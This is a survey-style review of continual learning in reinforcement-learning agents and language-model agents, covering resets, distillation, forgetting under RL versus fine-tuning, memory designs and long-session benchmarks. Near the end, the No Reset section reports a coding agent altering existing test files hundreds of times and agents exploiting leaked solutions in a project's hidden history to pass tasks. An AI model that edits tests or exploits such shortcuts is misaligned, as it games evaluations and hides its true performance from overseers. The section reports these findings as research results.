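Resets helped more at higher replay ratios, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, used resets to train agents with about ten times the usual number of updates. They explain that a high replay ratio uses up a network's ability to learn before the agent has collected enough data, so agents with higher ratios need more frequent resets. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead adjusts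 the replay ratio according to the critic's plasticity, which avoids severe damage early in training and allows more updates later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, extend resets to language models.

*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) points out that resets do not remove the bias completely, because the agent still replays old samples more often than new ones. Resets also cause a brief collapse in performance, which could be dangerous for a robot at work. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) avoid this collapse by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from the acting network's experience. At fixed intervals, the agent resets the acting network and the other takes over.

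A bigger problem for a task stream is that resets depend on the replay buffer. Emptying the buffer at each reset greatly reduced performance in Nikishin and colleagues' experiments. If the buffer no longer holds experience from an old task, a full reset erases the agent's skill at that task. The reset schedule also matters, because an agent that resets every 200,000 steps would never reset within one of CT8's blocks.

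These experiments all measured learning on a single task. They show that too many early updates can make it harder to learn from later data in that task, but they did not test whether those updates also slow learning on later tasks. This seems plausible, because a new task also requires the network to learn from data that differ from what it has already fitted.

### Reset and Distill

Ahn and colleagues' method, Reset and Distill, makes resets usable in a stream by storing old skills in a second network. For each task, the agent does the following:

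1. It starts with a randomly initialised policy network and critic, and trains them with SAC or PPO.
2. When the task ends, the trained policy generates a set of states and its action probabilities in them.
3. A separate, permanent policy network learns to copy these probabilities. It also rehearses small samples saved from earlier tasks.
4. The agent saves a small sample from the new task and resets the first policy and the critic.

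Policy consolidation for robots, by He and colleagues, later used a similar division between learning and storage. Ahn and colleagues tested their method on sequences of Meta-World tasks where they expected either little negative transfer (easy) or a lot (hard). In the table, transfer is the success rate at the end of a task's block minus that of a fresh agent. The results are averages over ten runs with SAC.

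| Method | Easy: transfer | Easy: forgetting | Hard: transfer | Hard: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| EWC | −0.07 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.51 |
| Cloning old policies | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Cloning, with concatenated ReLUs | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.56 | 0.07 |
| Reset and Distill | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

Cloning old policies prevented nearly all forgetting, but on the hard sequence the cloning agent's success on new tasks was still about 50 points below a fresh agent's, so forgetting explains almost none of the gap. Fine-tuning forgot less on the hard sequence than on the easy one, but probably only because it had learned less.

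Ahn and colleagues also let the new network use features from the permanent one, as Progress and Compress does. The agent failed to learn the pushing task after sweeping, even when they first reset the new network and its connections. The new network did not learn to ignore the unhelpful features, as one might hope it would in a progressive network. In the published version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they add that recent methods for increasing positive transfer do not solve the problem either.

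Like policy consolidation, Reset and Distill learns every task from scratch, so it can't use earlier learning that might otherwise speed up the next task. The transfer scores above don't show this drawback, because fresh agents already succeed almost every time on these tasks after 3 million steps, and earlier learning could barely raise the final score.

### Artificial change in small worlds

Tang, Xiong and colleagues, who introduced the Forager environment at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, object to how researchers usually study plasticity. Many papers add a hidden change to a known environment, such as the ant with changing friction, and never use the modified environment again. The environments also tend to be small and fully observable. An Atari game needs only 128 bytes of working memory, while an early DQN has over 1.7 million weights. In a larger world, an agent would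 see only its surroundings, and apparent changes might come from what it can't see.

Forager is a grid world in which the agent collects mushrooms and sees only the squares around it. In one experiment, the grid had two regions with purple and yellow mushrooms. At first, purple mushrooms in the top region gave a reward of +4 and yellow ones −2, while every mushroom in the bottom region was harmful. Then the top region became harmful and yellow mushrooms in the bottom region gave +4. The regions kept switching like this on a hidden schedule for 10 million steps. Tang, Xiong and colleagues tuned each agent on only the first 10% of its lifetime and ran it 30 times.

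PPO got much worse as the switches accumulated, while DQN declined slightly. Both still needed to keep learning, since their rewards fell when the experimenters froze their weights halfway through. Pulling the weights towards their initial values fully prevented PPO's decline and also helped DQN. Concatenated ReLUs and ReDo improved DQN too, mostly by helping it adapt faster after each switch. But none of these agents came close to a search program that knew the location and current reward of every mushroom.

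Memory helped more. DQN given a running average of its recent rewards as an extra input did as well as DQN with the best plasticity remedy. PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, showed no loss of plasticity and performed almost as well as the search program. It still performed worse when its weights were frozen, so it was relying on continued learning as well as memory.

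The experiment favours memory, because the same two situations keep returning and the agent can tell from recent rewards which one it is in. It also relies on a hidden switch in the rewards, like the experiments that Tang, Xiong and colleagues criticise. The last test is less predictable. It has four regions, each with its own species of mushroom and a reward that fluctuates over time. Whenever the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, a new species with a different colour and reward pattern replaces it.

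None of the PPO agents, with or without memory, lost plasticity over 10 million steps of this test. But none did better than a simple program that searched only the squares in view, although that program had the advantage of knowing the current rewards. The recurrent network did no better than the average of recent rewards. Tang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that current agents need too much data to keep up when they learn from a single stream of experience.

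## Language-model agents on a stream of tasks

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, and adds the results to its prompt, the text the model reads before writing more. The context window is the maximum length of the prompt.

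Language-model agents start a task stream with a lot of skill because they have already been trained on enormous amounts of text. They can learn from the stream in two ways. Further training can change the model's weights, which exposes it to the same forgetting as any other network. Alternatively, the weights can stay fixed while the agent saves notes, past attempts or whole conversations in an external memory and reads them back into its prompt during later tasks.

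### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*, using a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on maths problems, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all after training on maths.

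Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model's behaviour. They measure this distance as the KL divergence between the original and trained policies, averaged over inputs from the new task. CLEAR's loss for cloning old policies uses the same formula. In a small image-classification experiment, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against this distance, whichever method had trained the network ($R^2 = 0.96$, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit was looser in the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). In the small experiment, the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.58 even when the changes were weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC.

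In the small experiment, the network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the image. Suppose it sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "2" a probability of 0.1 and "9" a probability of 0.6. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it can remove the "9" and scale up "4" to 0.75 and "2" to 0.25. If the supervised examples always say "2", fine-tuning pushes the probability of "2" towards 1 and that of the equally correct "4" towards 0. The KL divergence from the new policy to the old one is 0.92 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect policy closest to the old one.

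They then tested whether the benefit comes from training on the model's own answers or from penalising wrong ones. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. When they chose supervised labels as close as possible to the original network's behaviour, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

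### Forgetting on newer tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests understated forgetting. Some used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model may have seen similar material in its original training. Luo and colleagues built a stream of five tasks published between May and October 2025, in which the model answers questions about medical books, navigation, illustrated maths problems, puzzles and financial charts. Each task has 1,400 to 8,000 training examples. They chose tasks that were relatively unfamiliar to the model and left it plenty of room to improve.

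The table shows results for a model with 4 billion weights that processes both images and text. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models, and Dr.GRPO and GSPO are later alternatives. The last column is the average score on 11 other benchmarks after the whole stream. The original model averaged 59.5% on these benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy at the end | Drop | Other benchmarks |
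|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 | 53.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 | – |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.3% | 44.7% | 10.6 | 51.8% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 | 64.3% |

Every standard reinforcement-learning method forgot a lot. After GRPO training, the model finished with 15% accuracy on navigation, below the 21% it had before any training. Leaving out the last task, which the model has had no time to forget, raises GSPO's drop to 17.7 points. Supervised fine-tuning still forgot more than any of the reinforcement-learning methods, so the two papers agree on the ranking. They disagree on whether reinforcement learning forgets little enough to make other protection unnecessary, and Luo and colleagues make a good case that other protection is still needed.

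GRPO can include a term that penalises KL divergence from an earlier policy. Luo and colleagues object that this divergence is measured on inputs from the current task, while forgetting is a change in behaviour on earlier tasks. They report that the penalty cut the drop in accuracy from 10.9 to 6.5 points for the 4-billion-weight model, but that across three model sizes it brought no consistent gain in final accuracy and consistently reduced learning on new tasks. These results do not directly contradict *RL's Razor*, whose models trained without an explicit penalty.

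Both papers could be right, because forgetting also depends on how much the tasks' inputs overlap. In the two-weight model, changing the output on a new input by 0.5 lowered the old output by 0.5 when the inputs overlapped. Without overlap, the old output would not have changed. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly compared training methods on the same new task and the same old benchmarks, where distance on the new task could predict forgetting well. In a stream of dissimilar tasks, the same distance can come with very different amounts of forgetting.

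### How CPO protects earlier tasks

Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Luo and colleagues propose, starts from a bound on forgetting. If rewards vary by at most $B_r$ and answers have at most $H$ tokens, the change in the average reward on an old task is at most

$$B_r\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, along answers that the old policy would write. The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 500 tokens, it guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if $\bar D$ is below 0.00004. It does identify what to control, but computing $\bar D$ requires data from the old tasks.

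For small weight changes, $\bar D$ is approximately a Fisher penalty, like the one in EWC, and even the diagonal of the Fisher matrix takes extra computation on a large model. CPO therefore guesses which weights matter from how far they moved:

1. Train on the first task with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. In each weight matrix, find the fraction $p$ of weights that moved furthest during the task, and add them to a protected set.
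3. Train on the next task with a penalty on moving the protected weights away from their values at the end of the previous task.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further task. The protected set only grows.

The loss during step 3 is

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}\big|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k\big|,$$

where $S$ is the protected set and $\tilde\theta$ are the previous weights. The penalty uses absolute values where EWC uses squares. Suppose the new task pulls on a protected weight with a constant force of 0.1. A squared penalty with stiffness 1 lets the weight move by 0.1 before the forces balance, while an absolute penalty of strength 1 does not let it move at all. Many small movements can add up to a large change in behaviour.

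Both choices mattered in the experiments. Accuracy at the end of the stream was 55.9% with GSPO alone and 56.2% when CPO protected a random set of weights. It was 57.4% with the right weights and a squared penalty, and 67.3% with the full method. The assumption that important weights move furthest holds exactly only under idealised conditions, and Luo and colleagues call movement a noisy proxy for Fisher information.

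CPO's average on the 11 other benchmarks rose from 59.5% to 64.3%, although its score on one of them, a test of understanding real-world photographs, fell from 68% to 49%. The method also requires the end of each task to be known. *CFA* (2026), a later method for reducing forgetting, builds on CPO's code and uses the same five tasks.

### Fixed weights and a growing memory

A network cannot forget if its weights never change. *CLIN* (2023) was an early agent that kept its weights fixed and learned by updating a written memory as it attempted tasks in a simulated science laboratory. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, another agent that learns by reflecting on its attempts. On new tasks, its memory raised its first-attempt scores by 13 points, and updating the memory during those tasks added another 7.

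But a stored experience helps only if the agent retrieves it at the right time, and the prompt has limited room. Old and new experiences compete for that room, as Hu, Long and Wang (2026) describe in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*. The agent can retrieve irrelevant memories, other memories can displace useful ones, and relevant ones become harder to find as the store grows. Their agent did 200 instances of an easier task and then 200 of a harder one in each of two simulated worlds, ALFWorld and BabyAI. They compared a memory that stored complete records of past attempts with one that stored general advice that a language model drew from those attempts.

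| Success on the harder task | ALFWorld, full records | ALFWorld, advice | BabyAI, full records | BabyAI, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54% | 54% | 49% | 49% |
| Memory of the harder task only | 80.5% | 65.5% | 53.5% | 46% |
| Memory of both tasks | 71% | 72% | 46% | 55% |

Memories of the easier task reduced success on the harder task by 7.5 to 9.5 points when stored as full records, but raised it by 6.5 to 9 points when stored as advice. In ALFWorld, the easier task was to put an object somewhere and the harder one was to clean it first, so an old record could lead the agent to skip the cleaning. Most of the damage in ALFWorld occurred in cases the agent could not solve without memory.

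Hu, Long and Wang conclude that advice transfers more safely. Forward transfer here is measured against the agent's own result without the earlier task, so a memory that works badly on one task alone has more to gain. The ALFWorld results therefore support the conclusion less than the transfer scores suggest, because both kinds of memory ended at about the same level and advice had started lower. The problem is clearer in BabyAI, where storing each piece of advice separately raised forward transfer from 9 points to 15, but final success fell from 55% to 47%.

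Mixing memories from different kinds of task also causes interference. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on code repair, with families of tasks that recurred over 12 rounds. Retrieving only the instructions learned from the same family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a further 27 comparisons with tasks in random order, this family-specific memory beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and one that used a single shared memory by 0.063, so the shared memory was slightly worse than not learning. Like using a separate mask for each task, this method requires knowing which family a task belongs to.

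### When stored facts stop being true

Memory can hurt an agent's performance by keeping outdated facts. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with a stream of 160 tasks in which the correct tool for a job changed without notice. While the old tool was wrong, an agent that only ever added to its memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The gap was similar when the tools operated on real files (20.3% against 29.8%).

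They give a simple condition for memory to do more harm than good. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated fact, $\eta$ the probability that it then acts on it, and $b$ the benefit from everything else in memory. Memory is worse than none when

$$\xi\,\eta > b.$$

If an agent retrieves an outdated fact half of the time and relies on it in 60% of those cases, its success rate falls by 0.3, so the rest of its memory has to raise the success rate by more than 0.3 for memory to help overall.

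TEPA, their remedy, labels each stored item with a key for what it is about, such as a type of task, and records how often it has succeeded and failed. It removes an item from use if

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{successes} + \text{failures} + 2} < 0.3$$

after at least five observations, or if the item's recent success rate falls below 0.34. The second rule is essential for quick adaptation. An item that had succeeded ten times would need 25 failures to meet the first condition, but if the agent looked only at the last three outcomes, two failures would be enough. TEPA succeeded 95% of the time during the change. Simply replacing the old item with the newest one did no better than accumulating, because the agent stored only successes and kept failing with the old tool.

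In these tests, a fixed program took the place of the language model, so they show how a memory rule affects an agent that follows its memory predictably. Zhou and colleagues also used a real language model to answer questions about updated facts. Accumulating memory scored 0.583, while TEPA and simple replacement both scored 0.890. But when a question required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 0.040.

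Outdated items are hard to find without such keys. Most memories search by similarity of meaning, and *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that a contradiction tends to be more similar to the original fact than a restatement is. For example, "The server uses port 8080" and "The server uses port 9090" differ by one number, while two statements of the same fact may use different words.

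Letting a language model decide what to change in an agent's memory creates new ways to forget. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model checked the five stored facts closest to each of 329 new statements and chose whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. Only 1.3% of the answers were then out of date, but the model had also deleted facts that the new statements did not affect. For 13.3% of the facts, no version was left to retrieve. Repeated rewriting can damage general lessons too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that got worse at the problems its memory came from. Forbidding the model to rewrite old entries raised the agent's score from 43.2 to 50.0, and also hiding the old entries while the model wrote new ones raised it to 70.0.

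An agent that only adds to its memory keeps outdated facts when they change, but editing the whole memory exposes every record to the editor's mistakes. A sensible compromise is to replace facts that have a clear key and leave records of experience unchanged.

### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model can do well on a stream without learning anything from it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. If $\bar r^{\text{exp}}$ and $\bar r^{\text{fresh}}$ are the average rewards and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average, the normalised gain is

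$$\frac{\bar r^{\text{exp}} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}.$$

This has the same form as Continual World's forward transfer, but it compares the system with itself.

The benchmark covers software engineering, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, database queries, poker and sales forecasts. Each domain has a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on it. In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading names. It has at most 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of them it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats. An agent that needs ten queries per question without experience and five with it raises its reward from 1/3 to 2/3, a normalised gain of 0.5 if the maximum reward is 1.

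The table shows some of the results, averaged over all six domains, for models released by April 2026. Cost is in dollars per run.

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 30.4 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 38.6 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 18.3 |
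| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.4 |
| Notes that the model keeps updating | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 31.5 |
| Full history in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 7.6 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 62.8 |

In Asawa and colleagues' results, no dedicated memory system clearly beat simply keeping the full history. They conclude that the history works better, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history, and the margins of error are up to 9 points. The benchmark's sequences are also fairly short, with tens of problems each, which limits how much a memory has to leave out.

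They split the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change in the environment, when the agent has only earlier experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so their gains came from adapting to each new version of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the most stability but adapted less well.

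Whether experience helps an agent also depends on whether later tasks can reuse it. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built streams of coding, research and language tasks in which later problems reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary streams, where reuse is not guaranteed. To diagnose memory designs, they used one that stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences. Good and bad memory designs were barely distinguishable on the ordinary streams, but differences in how well they learned were clear on the streams built for reuse. Gains from memory were often small on ordinary streams and on new problems, and memory sometimes made agents worse.

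*ContinualSkillBench* links 100 subtasks in each of five domains and orders them by difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain.

### A few examples or thousands

Agents can learn through the prompt from very little experience. In Asawa and colleagues' sales-forecasting task, rewards had risen by the third problem and stayed high. In ALFWorld, a memory of 200 practice attempts raised success on the harder task from 54% to 80.5%. Training the weights usually takes far more experience. The five-task stream in *RL Forgets!* has up to 8,000 training examples per task, and the model writes its own answers to them during training. A 2026 method for training agents on long sessions made three passes through 9,600 practice tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass, or about 230,000 attempts in all.

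These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show how much experience one way of learning needs relative to the other. They also leave out the experience from the model's original training. An agent that learns from a few examples in its prompt is probably doing something closer to Brunskill and Li's recognition step, identifying which familiar task it faces, than to learning a task from nothing. This would explain why the gains in the disease-outbreak task were close to zero. Domain experts judged the task's hidden structure learnable, but the models seemed to be misled by coincidental patterns.

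An agent that learns through its prompt has a time constant of a few problems on the exponential learning curve, but it levels off early. The best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the available improvement. Weight training is often too slow to help on a task that lasts a few dozen problems. Once an agent has improved as much as it can through its prompt, it needs a better memory or better weights to improve further.

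Memory also adds computation, because the model has to read it and some systems make extra model calls to maintain it. ACE cost eight times as much per run as Gemini 3 Flash with its full history, and gained about half as much. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) includes the calls that maintain memory in the cost of each episode. It provisionally recommends memory that overwrites old values for facts that change, such as addresses and schedules. It also found that agents often ignore correct memories, partly because old and new values appear together with nothing to show which is current.

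Continual Learning Bench rewards agents for using fewer database queries, so sample efficiency is itself the goal. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a fixed budget for each machine-learning research task in a sequence, and measures how earlier tasks change where an agent starts, what it explores and what it achieves on later ones.

### Sessions that never reset

Most tests of language-model agents reset the agent before each task, but people use coding and personal assistants in long sessions. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) removed the resets from two existing benchmarks without changing the tasks or the scoring. In GAIA2, an assistant does up to 20 tasks with email, messages, a calendar and contacts on a simulated phone. In SWE-Bench Pro, a coding agent fixes up to 40 problems in the same software project. The project's code returns to the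 right starting version for each problem, but the agent's conversation and own files remain. No task is repeated, so the difference from a fresh start measures transfer to new tasks and doesn't directly measure retention.

On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 1.7 points of their scores with resets, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Consistency fell even when the average barely changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

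All three models also worked less on each task, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens. On GAIA2 this began with the second task, long before the context window filled up. Part of the reduction came from useful reuse, since agents kept scripts and remembered how a project's code fitted together. But they also reused unchecked assumptions. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts in groups of ten and stopped after 130, and kept using it in later tasks. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks could account for part of the gap. DeepSeek v4 Pro changed existing test files 542 times in long sessions and 56 times in separate sessions.

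When the context window on SWE-Bench Pro grew from 200,000 to a million tokens, giving the agents more room for their history, all three models fell below their scores with resets, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Full history was a strong form of memory on Continual Learning Bench, but that benchmark deliberately fills the history with useful information, while the sessions here consist of ordinary tasks and reach 900,000 tokens.

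In a discarded trial run, a configuration error left the solutions in the project's hidden history. Agents in long sessions discovered this during the early tasks and solved every task from the third onward, while agents that started afresh on each task never discovered it. Agents that learn faster from a stream of tasks also learn unintended shortcuts faster.

### Training for long sessions

Froger and colleagues then used weight training to teach a model to handle its own history. Their method, Seq-RL, works as follows:

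1. The untrained model works through a sequence of tasks until its session is over about 100,000 tokens long. This history, which contains many failures, stays fixed.
2. From that point, the model attempts the next six tasks in a row, without a reset. It does this eight times.
3. Each task's reward combines its own result $r_i$ with the average result of the later tasks in the same attempt:

$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\,\frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j \qquad (i < 6).$$

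The last task's reward depends only on its own result. If a task succeeds ($r_i = 1$) but leaves the session in a state where later tasks average 0.4, its reward is 0.91. Reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights to increase these rewards.

One study trained a model with 30 billion weights on 9,600 assistant tasks. The average training reward rose from 0.537 to 0.555 when the tasks came one at a time, and from 0.232 to 0.443 when the same tasks followed a long history. The model could already do many of the tasks on their own, so most of what it had left to learn was how to work with a long history. The table shows success rates on new tasks, including software problems, which were not part of the training.

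| Training | GAIA2 search, long session | GAIA2 execution, long session | SWE-Bench Pro, separate tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 84.4% | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 87.9% | 82.1% | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a long history | 92.1% | 85.1% | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, no long history | 90.1% | 85.1% | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Seq-RL | 92.5% | 86.3% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

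The differences on GAIA2 are within the margins of error, but the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro is large. Training on single tasks did not help in long sessions. Training after a long history accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gain, while training on several tasks in a row mainly made the agent more efficient. Seq-RL generated 21% to 41% fewer tokens than the model trained on single tasks after a long history. It also kept testing its work in long sessions, spending 2.7 turns per software problem on tests, compared with about 1.1 for the untrained model.

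Seq-RL also improved the model's progress in all four domains of MemoryArena, a benchmark whose sessions depend on one another. The model's success rate on the physics problems rose from 35% to 55%. Froger and colleagues tested the method on only one model. They also did not measure whether training on long sessions made the model forget any of its general skills, whereas Luo and colleagues used 11 benchmarks to measure such forgetting.
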